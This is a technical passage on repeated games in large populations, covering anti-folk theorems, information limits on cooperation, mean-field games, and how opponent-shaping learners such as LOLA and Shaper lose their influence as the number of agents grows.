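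Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin extended the folk theorem to noisy public signals in 1994. The signals only have to make it statistically possible to detect deviations and to tell one player's deviation from another's. Even almost uninformative signals are enough, because very patient players can attach large consequences to them. But the theorem holds the number of players fixed as δ approaches 1, so it doesn't show how much more patience a larger group needs.

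### A one-bit signal with and without noise

An example from Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), *Repeated Games with Many Players*, shows how much noise matters. In every period, *N* players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives the share of players who cooperate, minus 0.5 if she cooperates herself. After each period, everyone sees a single bit that shows whether anyone defected.

Without noise, this bit can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Suppose all players cooperate until the bit indicates a defection, then defect forever. A defector gains slightly less than 0.5 once and loses 0.5 in every later period, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to deter her.

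Now suppose that each player independently has a 1% chance of trembling, which means doing the opposite of what she intended. With 1,000 players, one player's choice affects the bit only if the other 999 all cooperate. The probability of this is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 4 in 100,000. The punishment for a reported defection would therefore have to be more than 11,000 to deter her from defecting to save 0.5. Because about ten players tremble in a typical period, the bit reports a defection almost every time, so the group would punish itself almost constantly.

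A better bit would indicate whether more than some number of players defected. With a cut-off near ten, one player's choice changes the bit about 13% of the time, but with a million players and the best cut-off, this falls to 0.4%. According to Wolitzky, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky showed in 2000 that however the players' noisy outcomes are condensed into one bit, a player's influence on it must, on average, shrink at least as fast as 1/√*N*. A voter's chance of being pivotal in the bridge vote fell at the same rate.

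### Anti-folk theorems

Results that rule out such rewards and punishments in large populations are called anti-folk theorems. The earliest concerned markets. Green (1982), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, which first appeared in 1980, asked whether firms in a large market could sustain collusion by watching one another. He concluded that firms are not visible enough to do so unless information is extraordinarily precise.

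The cartel illustrates his point if farmers observe only the price. With 1,000 farmers, one who cheats by selling 8 extra tonnes lowers the price by 0.8 cents. If the weather also moves the price, with a standard deviation of one dollar, her cheating raises the probability of punishment by at most about 0.32 percentage points under any rule based on the season's price. To deter her with a permanent return to price taking, all later seasons together must count over 400 times as much as the present one, compared with 4/3 times when everyone could see her cheating.

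Green considered only trigger strategies, in which certain signals set off a punishment. Sabourian obtained a similar result in 1990 without this restriction. Both assumed that a single player's action hardly affects the distribution of signals. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) and al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000, 2001) derived this property from noise in each player's own outcome, like the trembles above. They concluded that with a fixed discount factor and a fixed number of possible signals, players in a large enough population behave almost myopically, meaning that each does nearly what would be best for her if there were no future.

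In Wolitzky's explanation, one player's action changes the signal with a probability of order 1/√*N*, and her stake in later periods is at most of order 1/(1 − δ). The product of the two vanishes if (1 − δ)√*N* grows without limit.

### Differential privacy as a bound on punishment

The early theorems describe limits and do not specify how large a population has to be. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, obtained explicit bounds using differential privacy, a condition from computer science that Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect individuals whose records are in a database. It limits how much any one record can change the probability of any published result. Pai and colleagues apply it to players' actions instead of records.

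Let *P*ₐ(*E*) be the probability that the signal falls in some set *E* when the players' actions are *a*. The signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every such set and for any two lists of actions *a* and *a′* that differ in only one player's action,

*P*ₐ(*E*) ≤ e^ε·*P*ₐ′(*E*) + γ.

When ε and γ are both close to zero, one player's action has little effect on the probability that the signal falls in any given set.

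This limits how strongly the others can react to her. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that in some period a player could gain *g* by switching to the action that is best for her in that period alone. The others' later behaviour can depend on her switch only through the signal. Her average payoff in later periods also lies between 0 and 1, so a change of this size in the signal's probabilities can lower its expected value by at most ε + γ. In equilibrium, she must not want to switch, so

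*g* ≤ δ/(1 − δ)·(ε + γ).

Since this holds for every player, in every period they must play an approximate Nash equilibrium of the stage game, the game they would face if they met only once. If players receive private signals instead of a public one, Pai and colleagues reach the slightly weaker conclusion that play must be an approximate correlated equilibrium. Players may then coordinate through what they have privately observed, but none can gain much by deviating in any period.

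Suppose, for example, that after each period the actions of ten randomly chosen players out of 1,000 become public. This signal satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and γ = 0.01. If δ is 0.9, no player can have a reason to forgo more than 0.09 in any period. If δ is 0.99, the bound is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. The bound is therefore useful only when the population is large relative to the players' patience.

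Many signals become more private as the population grows. If everyone sees the share of players who chose each action, plus normally distributed noise of a fixed size, ε + γ falls at a rate of √(log *n*)/*n*. Pai and colleagues also consider players who privately receive a noisy estimate of what each of their actions would have earned, which simple learning rules often rely on. If no player can change another's payoff by more than *μ*, the scope for punishment vanishes as long as *μ* falls sufficiently faster than 1/√*n*. In the computer game, one buyer changes another's payoff by at most 0.9/*n*, which falls more than fast enough.

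Players cannot easily evade the result by analysing or combining their signals. Analysis cannot make a private signal less private, and a combination of several private signals, such as a noisy price and a noisy count of actions, is still private, though with larger values of ε and γ. But the privacy condition cannot hold in every game. In Pai and colleagues' model, a player's payoff depends only on her own action and her signal, so if one person's action matters greatly to others, as the expert's did in Kalai's example, it must also affect their signals.

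Whether losing the folk theorem is bad depends on which equilibria are lost. Players can no longer use the threat of future punishment to sustain cooperation that the stage game does not support, but a group can't use it to sustain coercion either. Pai and colleagues add that predictions become sharper because far fewer equilibria remain.

### How much information a large group needs

The results so far are for a signal that does not become richer as the population grows. In practice, a larger group may collect more information. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore let the number of players, their patience and the quality of the signal vary together.

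In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome, subject to independent noise. For instance, the action could be what she intends to do and the outcome what she actually does. The public signal depends only on these outcomes. They measure its quality by its channel capacity *C*, a concept from information theory, which is the most that observing the signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the outcomes. A signal with *k* equally likely values has a capacity of at most log *k*, so the limit for a single bit is log 2, or about 0.69.

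Their impossibility theorem is about the average amount, across players, that each could gain in a single period by deviating. In every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, this average is at most

*K*·√( δ/(1 − δ) · *C*/*N* ),

where *K* depends only on the amount of noise and the range of payoffs. Cooperation therefore fails when (1 − δ)*N*/*C* is very large, or in other words, when the information available per player is small compared with the rate at which players discount the future.

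The proof combines three facts:

- A player's action can affect the signal only through her outcome. If it had a large effect, the signal would reveal a lot about that outcome.
- The outcomes are independent of one another, so the amounts that the signal reveals about each of them add up to at most *C*. It therefore reveals at most *C*/*N* about the average player.
- A player's incentive to forgo a gain today is limited by her patience and by her effect on the signal. This bound comes from a companion paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*.

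The square root comes from the bound in the companion paper. Suppose that a group reviews a player's record every *T* periods. For the review to matter to her, *T* can't be much longer than 1/(1 − δ), the horizon over which she cares about the future. Over *T* periods, random variation in her record is of order √*T*, so a single period's signal changes the outcome of the review with a probability of only about 1/√*T*. As she becomes more patient, the consequences of the review grow in proportion to *T*, but her incentive in each period grows only like √*T*.

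Earlier arguments, adapted to this setting, ruled out cooperation only when (1 − δ)²*N* was large relative to the information in the signal. If players discount the future by 1% per period, then, ignoring constants, those arguments require well over 10,000 players per unit of information, while the new theorem requires well over 100. The new theorem also implies that for a fixed δ, the amount of information a group needs to cooperate grows in proportion to its size.

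The theorem describes this scaling better than it locates the point where cooperation ends. The constant *K* is large when noise is rare. With 1% trembles, it is about 140 times the range of payoffs. In the game with a one-bit signal and a δ of 0.9, the bound rules out full cooperation only above about a million players, although full cooperation is already hard to sustain in a group of 1,000.

How restrictive the condition is depends on what people observe. When they see only an aggregate, such as a market price, the pollution of a lake or the output of a team, *C* stays roughly constant as the group grows, so the horizon 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to *N*. But if people observe one another separately, *C* grows with the group. The rating systems on eBay and Airbnb, for example, collect information about each participant, so the information per player need not fall as the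 platform grows. The ratings have to be honest, however. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers used to retaliate against buyers who rated them badly, which probably led the company to stop letting sellers rate buyers in 2008.

The bound applies to the average player, so a few players can be exceptions. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market in which one seller chooses between high and low quality and everyone else decides whether to buy. When the seller provides high quality and everyone buys, only she is tempted to deviate, so a signal about her alone is enough to sustain this outcome, however many buyers there are.

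### Auditing individuals and punishing everyone

A group can deter defection without observing every action. Suppose that in the cooperation game, a public audit reveals each player's action with a probability of 10% in every period. If defecting saves a player 0.5, the penalty for a revealed defection has to be about 5 to deter her, which is what she would get from ten periods of full cooperation. Neither the audit probability nor the penalty depends on the size of the group. If each of 1,000 players defects by mistake 1% of the time, the audits catch about one of these mistakes per period, so the penalties reduce the average payoff by only 0.005 per period.

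The group can impose such penalties within the game itself. Sugaya and Wolitzky show how it can favour some players over others, for instance by having the disfavoured players cooperate more often. They prove a folk theorem for random auditing, under which cooperation is possible when (1 − δ)*N*·log *N*/*C* goes to zero. This condition differs from the one in their impossibility theorem only by the factor log *N*, so random auditing uses limited information almost as well as possible.

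The extra factor of log *N* comes from the chance that some player is unlucky. In the equilibrium that Sugaya and Wolitzky construct, players accumulate rewards and penalties over a long block of periods and settle them at the start of the next one. If a player's total is unusually large, the next block cannot fit any more, so she no longer has a reason to cooperate, and everyone else has to change their behaviour too. This is very unlikely for any given player, but the more players there are, the more likely it is to happen to at least one. The blocks must therefore be longer, and the players more patient, in proportion to log *N*. This growth is slow, since log *N* only doubles from a thousand players to a million.

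Collective punishment is far less effective. Suppose the group sees exactly how many players defected in each period, and everyone defects forever once this number reaches some cut-off. If the cut-off is low, trembles trigger the punishment too often, and if it is high, one player's action rarely affects whether the punishment starts. The following table shows, for the game with a cost of 0.5 and 1% trembles, the cut-off that requires the least patience and how much all future periods together must then count relative to the present one.

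| Players | Expected trembles | Best cut-off | Weight of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21 | about 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 200 | more than 10¹⁸ |

Let *L* be each player's total loss when the group carries out the punishment. To deter a player, *L* times the chance that she is pivotal must be at least her gain from defecting, about 0.5. But *L* times the chance that trembles alone trigger the punishment can't exceed the value of cooperation, about 0.49 per period. The chance of being pivotal must therefore be at least as large as the chance of an accidental punishment. In a large group, this is true only if the cut-off is about twice the expected number of trembles. The probability of so many trembles falls exponentially with the size of the group, so *L* must be exponentially large.

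Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that every scheme of this kind, in which the players' future payoffs all move along a single line, fails unless 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with *N*. Better information doesn't help, because a collective punishment uses only one bit of it.

Sugaya and Wolitzky claim that large groups rely on individual monitoring and targeted penalties, and they give the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers as a real example. This cartel organizes more than 7,000 producers and accounts for over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors each member's sales. Members who break its rules may have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and they can face fines, legal action and eventually the loss of their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky think fear of a price war has little to do with the producers' compliance. The example supports their claim about large groups,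 but because the government authorizes the cartel, it is weaker evidence that a group of this size could enforce such an agreement by itself.

Collective punishment needs much less patience in some models without noise. Suppose that players meet anonymously in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates until she meets a defector and then defects forever. A single defection eventually spreads to the whole population. Wolitzky explains that because the number of defectors grows exponentially at first, players can sustain cooperation if (1 − δ)·log *N* is small. But if each of 1,000 players defects by mistake 1% of the time, about ten will defect in the first period, and cooperation will soon collapse. Wolitzky argues that if even a few players may be irrational, communities need personalized sanctions, which require a great deal of information and communication.

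### Public goods when no one is pivotal

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that large groups almost never fund a project that requires everyone's voluntary consent. This follows from each member's small chance of being pivotal.

Suppose that a drainage scheme costs 4 dollars per villager. Each villager values it at either 10 dollars or 2 dollars, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The average value is 6 dollars, so a large village should almost certainly build it. Let *p*ᴴ be the probability that the village builds the scheme when a given villager reports a high value, *p*ᴸ the probability when she reports a low one, and Δ the difference between them. Three conditions limit what the village can charge:

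- Villagers who value the scheme at 2 dollars must consent, so their expected payment is at most 2*p*ᴸ.
- Villagers who value it at 10 dollars must not gain by understating, so their expected payment can exceed that of the others by at most 10Δ.
- Average payments must cover the expected cost per villager, which is 2(*p*ᴴ + *p*ᴸ).

The first two conditions limit the average payment to 2*p*ᴸ + 5Δ. Comparing this limit with the cost gives *p*ᴸ ≤ 1.5Δ, so the overall probability of building the scheme is at most 2Δ. Δ can't exceed a voter's chance of being pivotal in a majority vote, which is about 0.8/√*n*. The probability that the village builds the scheme is therefore at most 16% with about 100 villagers, and at most 1.6% with 10,000.

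Repetition does not necessarily solve this problem, even if everyone can see who contributes. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies large populations in which each person has a small probability of being a "bad apple" who never contributes. In one example, people decide in every period whether to work for the public good. They can also send money to one another, and so could reward those who work, but a small part of each payment is lost.

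A "bad apple", who never works and never sends money, still enjoys the public good and bears none of the costs. The others can send money to each other, but this can't raise their average payoff above hers, so bad apples do better on average than the rest whenever the rest contribute. In a large population, one more bad apple makes almost no difference to how the others behave, because nobody knows exactly how many there are. An ordinary person could therefore imitate a bad apple and do about as well as one. In equilibrium this can't be profitable, so almost nobody contributes.

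Cooperation becomes possible if the group can fine non-contributors without their consent, because fines can push their payoffs below the average. It also becomes possible in a prisoner's dilemma where people meet in pairs and know whom they are facing, since they can refuse to cooperate with a known defector while cooperating with everyone else. In these models, cooperation depends on whether the group can make defectors worse off than the average person. Rewards for contributors do not make defectors worse off than average when the contributors have to pay for them.

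### Mean-field games

Mean-field games are models of very large populations in which each agent faces only the distribution of everyone's positions. A position could be a place or a stock of capital, for example. In the simplest case, agent *i*'s position *X*ᵢ changes according to

d*X*ᵢ = αᵢ d*t* + d*W*ᵢ,

where αᵢ is the direction and speed that she chooses and *W*ᵢ is random noise, independent across agents. Her payoff depends on her position, her choice of αᵢ and the empirical distribution of positions. In a mean-field equilibrium, all agents respond optimally to a distribution that they take as given, and their responses together produce that distribution. This is the counterpart of price taking in a continuum economy.

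Theorists want to know whether the equilibria of games with *n* agents approach a mean-field equilibrium as *n* grows. If agents can't see one another, they can't react to any one agent's actions, so we should expect convergence. Convergence is less obvious with feedback strategies, where each agent's choice depends on the positions of all the others. An agent who changes course may then cause others to change theirs, and so have an outsized effect on the distribution.

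*On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker, 2018) proves that this influence disappears in the limit for games of fixed length, even if agents remember the whole history of everyone's positions. The key idea of the proof is that, on average, not too many agents can be influential at the same time. Every limit of the finite-agent equilibria is a weak mean-field equilibrium, in which the distribution may remain random even with infinitely many agents, but each agent still takes it as given. If there is only one such equilibrium, the finite-agent equilibria converge to it.

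Noise is essential here too. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2019), in *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games*, explain that when random shocks move everyone, others cannot tell from an agent's position whether she has deviated. They point out that Lacker's result could not extend to agents who observe one another's choices of αᵢ directly, because such agents could detect and punish a deviation, as in a folk theorem.

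Cardaliaguet and Rainer also show that observing positions is enough for punishment if the game never ends. In their example, each agent minimizes her average cost over an infinite horizon. One part of this cost depends on her own position and movement, and the other, *F*, depends only on where the other agents are. There is exactly one mean-field equilibrium, but as the number of agents grows, the equilibria of the finite games can approach any cost in an interval. The lower end of the interval is the smallest cost a central planner could achieve, which is strictly below the cost in the mean-field equilibrium. The upper end is the cost to an agent who minimizes the first part of her cost while the others arrange themselves to make *F* as high as possible. Punishment can therefore sustain full cooperation in an arbitrarily large population, and also outcomes worse than the mean-field equilibrium.

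The contrast with Lacker's theorem fits what Sugaya and Wolitzky found about collective punishment, although their model is different. In Cardaliaguet and Rainer's game, agents can hurt a deviator only by shifting the whole distribution, which also hurts everyone else. Noise makes it hard to do this reliably in response to one agent over a fixed period, but over an infinite horizon, an agent who keeps deviating leaves more and more evidence in her path. The agents care only about the long-run average, so they lose nothing by waiting until the evidence is strong enough, however long that takes in a larger population.

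## How the shaping term in a learner's update shrinks with the number of agents

In a repeated game, players reward or punish another player as part of their strategies. Naive learners instead adjust whenever another agent changes which actions benefit them most, so a shaper can steer them without any threat or agreement. How strongly it tries to steer them depends on the shaping term in its update, which usually shrinks as the number of agents grows.

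### The update with many agents

Let *V*ᵢ be agent *i*'s expected payoff and let *θ*ᵢ describe its policy, which for simplicity is a single number. A naive learner *j* changes *θ*ⱼ by *α*·∂*V*ⱼ/∂*θ*ⱼ, where *α* is its learning rate. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), Foerster and colleagues have the shaper maximise its payoff as it will be after the others' next step. They write out the update for two agents and remark that the derivation works for any number. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, carry it out for *n* agents. For small steps, shaper *i* maximises approximately

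*V*ᵢ + *α* Σⱼ (∂*V*ᵢ/∂*θ*ⱼ)(∂*V*ⱼ/∂*θ*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other agents. Differentiating this with respect to *θ*ᵢ gives three parts:

- The own gradient, ∂*V*ᵢ/∂*θ*ᵢ, is all that a naive learner uses.
- The anticipation term, *α* Σⱼ (∂²*V*ᵢ/∂*θ*ᵢ∂*θ*ⱼ)(∂*V*ⱼ/∂*θ*ⱼ), adjusts to where the others are heading anyway.
- The shaping term, *α* Σⱼ (∂*V*ᵢ/∂*θ*ⱼ)(∂²*V*ⱼ/∂*θ*ᵢ∂*θ*ⱼ), comes from changing where they are heading.

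The first factor of the shaping term, ∂*V*ᵢ/∂*θ*ⱼ, is how much the shaper gains if agent *j* changes its policy slightly. The second, ∂²*V*ⱼ/∂*θ*ᵢ∂*θ*ⱼ, is the shaper's leverage, meaning how much a change in its own policy alters the direction of *j*'s update. The learning rate *α* determines how far *j* moves in that direction. If any of the three is zero for some agent, the shaper has no reason to influence that agent.

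Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipation term to focus on shaping. Letcher and colleagues put it back because it helps learning converge. They also found that agents using the anticipation term without the shaping term mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the shaping term falls like 1/*n*

How these terms scale with *n* is our own calculation and does not come from either paper. Suppose that each agent's payoff depends on its own policy and on the population average *m*, so that *V*ᵢ = *f*(*θ*ᵢ, *m*) for some smooth function *f*. Write *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the derivatives of *f* with respect to its first and second arguments, and *f*₁₂ and *f*₂₂ for the derivatives of *f*₁ and *f*₂ with respect to *m*. A single agent has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so

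∂*V*ᵢ/∂*θ*ⱼ = *f*₂/*n* and ∂²*V*ⱼ/∂*θ*ᵢ∂*θ*ⱼ = *f*₁₂/*n* + *f*₂₂/*n*².

Both factors are of order 1/*n*, so their product is of order 1/*n*². There are *n* − 1 such products, so the shaping term is of order 1/*n*. The own gradient, *f*₁ + *f*₂/*n*, generally does not shrink. The anticipation term does not shrink either, because each of the *n* − 1 others contributes *f*₁₂/*n* times a gradient of order 1. In Azevedo and Budish's analysis of the gain from a lie, anticipation corresponds to the part that comes from adaptation, which remains in a large population, and shaping corresponds to the part that comes from influence, which shrinks toward zero.

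In the grain valley, a farmer who sells *q* tonnes earns (24 − *m*)*q* − *q*²/2 dollars, where *m* is the average quantity sold. Suppose every farmer sells 6 tonnes and is learning to sell more. Each season, a naive farmer adds 0.1 tonnes for every dollar that one more tonne would have added to her profit, so *α* is 0.1. A shaping farmer's update then has the following terms, in dollars per tonne.

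| Farmers | Own gradient | Anticipation term | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.00 | −0.45 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 11.40 | −1.03 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 11.94 | −1.18 | 0.0059 |
| 1,000 | 11.99 | −1.20 | 0.0006 |

The shaping term falls from 1.7% of the own gradient with two farmers to 0.005% with a thousand. The anticipation term grows slightly, because a farmer who expects everyone else to expand should expand less herself, however many farmers there are.

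We can trace the shaping term with a hundred farmers. If the shaper sells one more tonne, the price falls by one cent. Each of the other 99 farmers then sells 0.001 tonnes less next season than she otherwise would have. Together they hold back 0.099 tonnes, which raises the price by about a tenth of a cent. The shaper earns this increase on 6 tonnes, or 0.59 cents. With a thousand farmers, the others would together hold back almost the same amount, 0.0999 tonnes, but this would raise the price only a tenth as much. In a large valley, the shaper therefore still affects the others' total sales, like the buyer who took an extra tonne, but her gain from that effect shrinks toward zero.

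As learning comes to rest, the own gradient goes to zero, so even a tiny shaping term can exceed it. Letcher and colleagues show that LOLA can push agents away from an equilibrium for this reason. Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping, avoids the problem by fading out the shaping term near points where all the own gradients are zero. In the valley, though, LOLA's push is small. If one farmer uses LOLA and the others are naive, she ends up selling 0.09 tonnes more than in the Nash equilibrium when there are ten farmers, and 0.012 tonnes more when there are a hundred. Her extra profit falls from 4.2 cents a season to 0.06 cents, roughly like 1/*n*².

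### Public goods and pairwise meetings

The shaping term can also be exactly zero. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, use an *n*-player prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating, and each co-player who cooperates adds two points to her payoff. Suppose that each agent's policy is just a probability *θ* of cooperating, whatever has happened before. Then, up to a constant,

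*V*ᵢ = 2 Σⱼ *θ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ.

The first factor is 2, so the shaper would gain a lot if the others cooperated more. But every naive learner's gradient is −1 whatever the shaper does, so the leverage is zero even with two players.

Shaping in this game requires policies that respond to past behaviour. Suppose the shaper cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round, while everyone else keeps their unconditional policies. A naive learner who cooperates still loses one point, but she now raises the shaper's probability of cooperating by 1/(*n* − 1), which is worth 2/(*n* − 1) points to her. With one co-player, she therefore gains a net point by cooperating, and she learns to cooperate. With two co-players, the gain and loss cancel out. With more than two, the loss exceeds the gain, so she learns to defect.

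In this version of the game, the shaping term does not shrink as the group grows. The shaper's influence on each learner falls as 1/*n*, but there are *n* − 1 learners to influence, and each one's cooperation is worth about two points to the shaper in a group of any size. The shaper therefore has a steady incentive to reciprocate more strongly. This does not guarantee that the learners will cooperate, because in a group of four even full reciprocity does not make cooperation the more rewarding choice.

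A shaper could offer each learner a stronger reward by cooperating only if all the others did. If everyone else is cooperating, each learner is pivotal and gains two points by cooperating. But with ten agents, if the naive learners each cooperate half the time, the chance that a given learner is pivotal is 1 in 256, and her expected reward is less than 0.01 points.

Suppose that agents meet at random in pairs, earn *g*(*θ*ᵢ, *θ*ⱼ) at each meeting, and use the same policy with everyone. Each agent's payoff is the average over its *n* − 1 possible partners. The shaper is only one of the partners from whom each agent learns, and it gets only a small part of the benefit when an agent changes, so both factors in the shaping term are of order 1/(*n* − 1). Their product is of order 1/(*n* − 1)², and summing over all *n* − 1 partners gives a shaping term of order 1/(*n* − 1). If the shaping term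 is 20% of the own gradient with a single partner, it is 2.2% in a population of ten and 0.2% in a population of a hundred, assuming that the others all have the same policy.

The result can be different if agents keep a separate policy for each partner. Ann then learns how to treat Bob only from Bob's behaviour, and Bob receives the whole benefit of what he teaches her. If Ann adjusts that policy by a fixed step each time they meet, the relationship is a two-player game, and the shaping term keeps the same size relative to the own gradient however many other partners they have. A larger population may only make them meet less often and so learn more slowly. If the learning rate instead applies to Ann's average payoff over all her partners, each meeting counts for less as *n* grows, and the ratio again falls like 1/(*n* − 1).

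When agents use one policy for everybody, raising the learning rate in proportion to *n* would not restore the shaper's relative influence. It would enlarge the shaping term, but it would enlarge every other partner's effect by the same factor, so the shaper's share of what each agent learns from would still be 1/(*n* − 1). Agents based on neural networks probably fall between this case and the case of a separate policy for each partner, since they can treat partners differently but use the same parameters to do so.

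### Advantage Alignment and its sum over co-players

LOLA also becomes less practical with many agents, because the shaper has to know or estimate every other agent's parameters. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by working with advantages. An agent's advantage at time *t* is how much the actions taken then raise its expected return. The paper assumes that the co-players try to maximise their own returns and choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the return they expect from it. A larger *β* means that they favour better actions more strongly.

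The shaper then replaces its own advantage in a standard learning algorithm with

*A*ᵢ(*t*) + *βδ* Σⱼ [Σₖ *δ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ *A*ᵢ(*k*)] *A*ⱼ(*t*),

where *δ* is the discount factor, *j* runs over all the co-players and *k* over all earlier times. The expression in square brackets summarises how well things have gone for the shaper so far, with more weight on recent events. If they have gone well, the shaper becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit the others. If they have gone badly, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains for two agents, the extra term pushes against the other agent's interests. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produces behaviour close to tit-for-tat. Unlike LOLA's shaping term, the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, because all the actions in use there have an advantage of zero.

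The formula sums the co-players' advantages without dividing by their number. In a game with a smooth average, the shaper's action changes each co-player's payoff by an amount of order 1/*n*, so its total effect on them does not shrink as *n* grows. Whether the extra term matters in a large population then depends on the expression in square brackets.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* analyses this expression. If agents estimate their expected returns perfectly, the expression averages zero. But in training, these estimates lag behind an agent's improving policy, so actions tend to look better than expected and the average is a positive number *b*. The shaper's update then includes the sum of the co-players' advantages, weighted by *βδb*. When this weight equals 1, that part of the update is the same as if the agent were learning to maximise everyone's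 total reward.

Such a bias towards cooperation can persist in a population of any size, but it is not influence in the sense used here, because it would push the agent to help the others even if they never learned. Success with many agents is therefore weak evidence of shaping unless the experimenters separate the two effects, for instance by subtracting the average *b*. The sum also becomes noisier as co-players join. If their advantages vary independently, the noise grows like √*n*, while the part due to the shaper's own action stays about the same size.

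### Meta-learned shapers and Kalai's theorem

A meta-learned shaper optimises over the whole course of its co-players' learning. One such method is Shaper, which Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) developed in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* by simplifying the approach of Lu and colleagues. The co-players update after every episode, while Shaper's parameters change only at the end of a trial of many episodes, to increase its total return over the trial. Shaper can still adapt within a trial because its memory carries over between episodes.

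A trial resembles one of Kalai's extensive versions. If his theorem applied, it would bound what a shaper could gain in a large population.

Some features of a trial fit Kalai's assumptions, which allow players to commit to a plan and to revise their actions. The shaper in effect commits to a plan by keeping its parameters fixed, and the co-players revise their actions after each episode. The underlying game, not the training method, determines whether payoffs depend smoothly on the distribution of actions.

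The payoffs do not fit the theorem, for the same reason as in repeated games. In an extensive version, only the final actions count, but Shaper collects a return in every episode. It can therefore profit from co-players while they are still learning, even if they end up exactly where they would have without Shaper. If an entire trial were treated as one large game, with each agent's plan for the trial as its action, the theorem would require payoffs to depend smoothly on the distribution of these plans, and it would still cover only equilibria of that larger game.

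Naive learners are generally not in such an equilibrium. Kalai's proof relies on players ignoring a deviation, but the naive learners' rule makes them respond a little to everyone.

The starting point differs too, because Khan and colleagues draw the co-players at random at the start of each trial. Away from equilibrium, an agent in a population of any size can gain a lot just by adapting well, so a shaper may earn more than a naive learner without influencing anyone. To measure its influence, one could simulate the co-players' learning without the shaper and calculate how much an agent could have earned against that fixed sequence of policies.

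Three premises of Kalai's theorem fail here, so it does not limit what a meta-learned shaper can gain, but smoothness does. If each update depends smoothly on the population average, one agent's effect on that average after a fixed number of updates is of order 1/*n*, although the constant can grow quickly with the number of updates. In the valley, where learning settles down, looking further ahead makes only a modest difference. If a farmer commits to the best possible quantity and waits for the naive farmers to adjust fully, the farmer gains 12 cents a season with ten farmers and 0.17 cents with a hundred. This is about three times the gain with LOLA, but it shrinks at the same rate as the number of farmers grows.

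A meta-learned shaper's behavior also depends on its training partners. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), shapers trained with Lu and colleagues' method against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, while two such shapers trained against each other learn to reciprocate.

### Totals and thresholds

The 1/*n* result applies to one shaper that looks one step ahead in a game where payoffs depend smoothly on an average. If payoffs depend on a total instead, the shaping term can grow with the population. Letcher and colleagues describe two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but the bicycle works best when their forces nearly cancel out. If *S* is the sum of the forces and *x*ᵢ is a rider's own force, with backward pedalling counted as negative, her loss is *S*² − 2*x*ᵢ. The riders are in equilibrium whenever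 *S* is 1. Two LOLA agents with a learning rate of 0.1 push too hard, because each expects the other to give way. *S* settles at 4/3, and their average loss is 4/9, compared with 0 at equilibrium.

As more riders with the same kind of loss join, no factor in the shaping term shrinks, and the number of terms grows as *n* − 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, *S* settles at 1.02 with two LOLA riders, 1.33 with eleven and 3 with twenty-one.

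Thresholds weaken the result in another way. In one of Souly and colleagues' games, everyone receives 5 if more than a certain number of agents cooperate, and each cooperator loses 3. If agents cooperate at random, as residents voted in the bridge example, a learner's chance of being pivotal is at most of order 1/√*n*. The first factor in the shaping term is proportional to this chance. The second is at most of order 1/*n*, because the shaper can only slightly change how likely a learner is to be pivotal. Summed over *n* − 1 learners, the shaping term can therefore be of order 1/√*n*, so making the population a hundred times as large reduces it only tenfold. This requires the expected number of cooperators to be close to the threshold. Far from the threshold, the shaping term is practically zero.

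### Many shapers at once

The small effects of many shapers might add up, but in the valley this depends on whether they act separately. When all the farmers use LOLA in its original form, each still has a shaping term of order 1/*n*. Total sales at rest exceed those in the Nash equilibrium by 0.49 tonnes with ten farmers, 0.59 tonnes with a hundred and 0.60 tonnes with a thousand. With a thousand farmers, the average farmer therefore sells only 0.0006 tonnes more, and the price hardly changes.

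LOLA mispredicts the other agents in this case because it assumes they are naive learners. *COLA* (2022) identifies this inconsistency as a flaw in the method. It matters little in a large population with a smooth average, because a shaper's step differs from a naive learner's only by a term of order 1/*n*, and correcting the prediction would change the shaping term by order 1/*n*².

The outcome changes if a group of farmers learns as a bloc, choosing one quantity for all its members. Suppose the bloc contains a share *s* of the farmers in a large valley. If each member sells one more tonne, the price falls by *s* dollars, and every farmer outside the bloc sells *αs* tonnes less next season than she otherwise would. This raises the price by *αs*(1 − *s*) dollars, which does not depend on the number of farmers. With the same starting point and learning rate as before, a bloc of one tenth of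 the farmers, such as 100,000 among a million, has a shaping term of 0.054, the same as a single farmer in a valley of ten.

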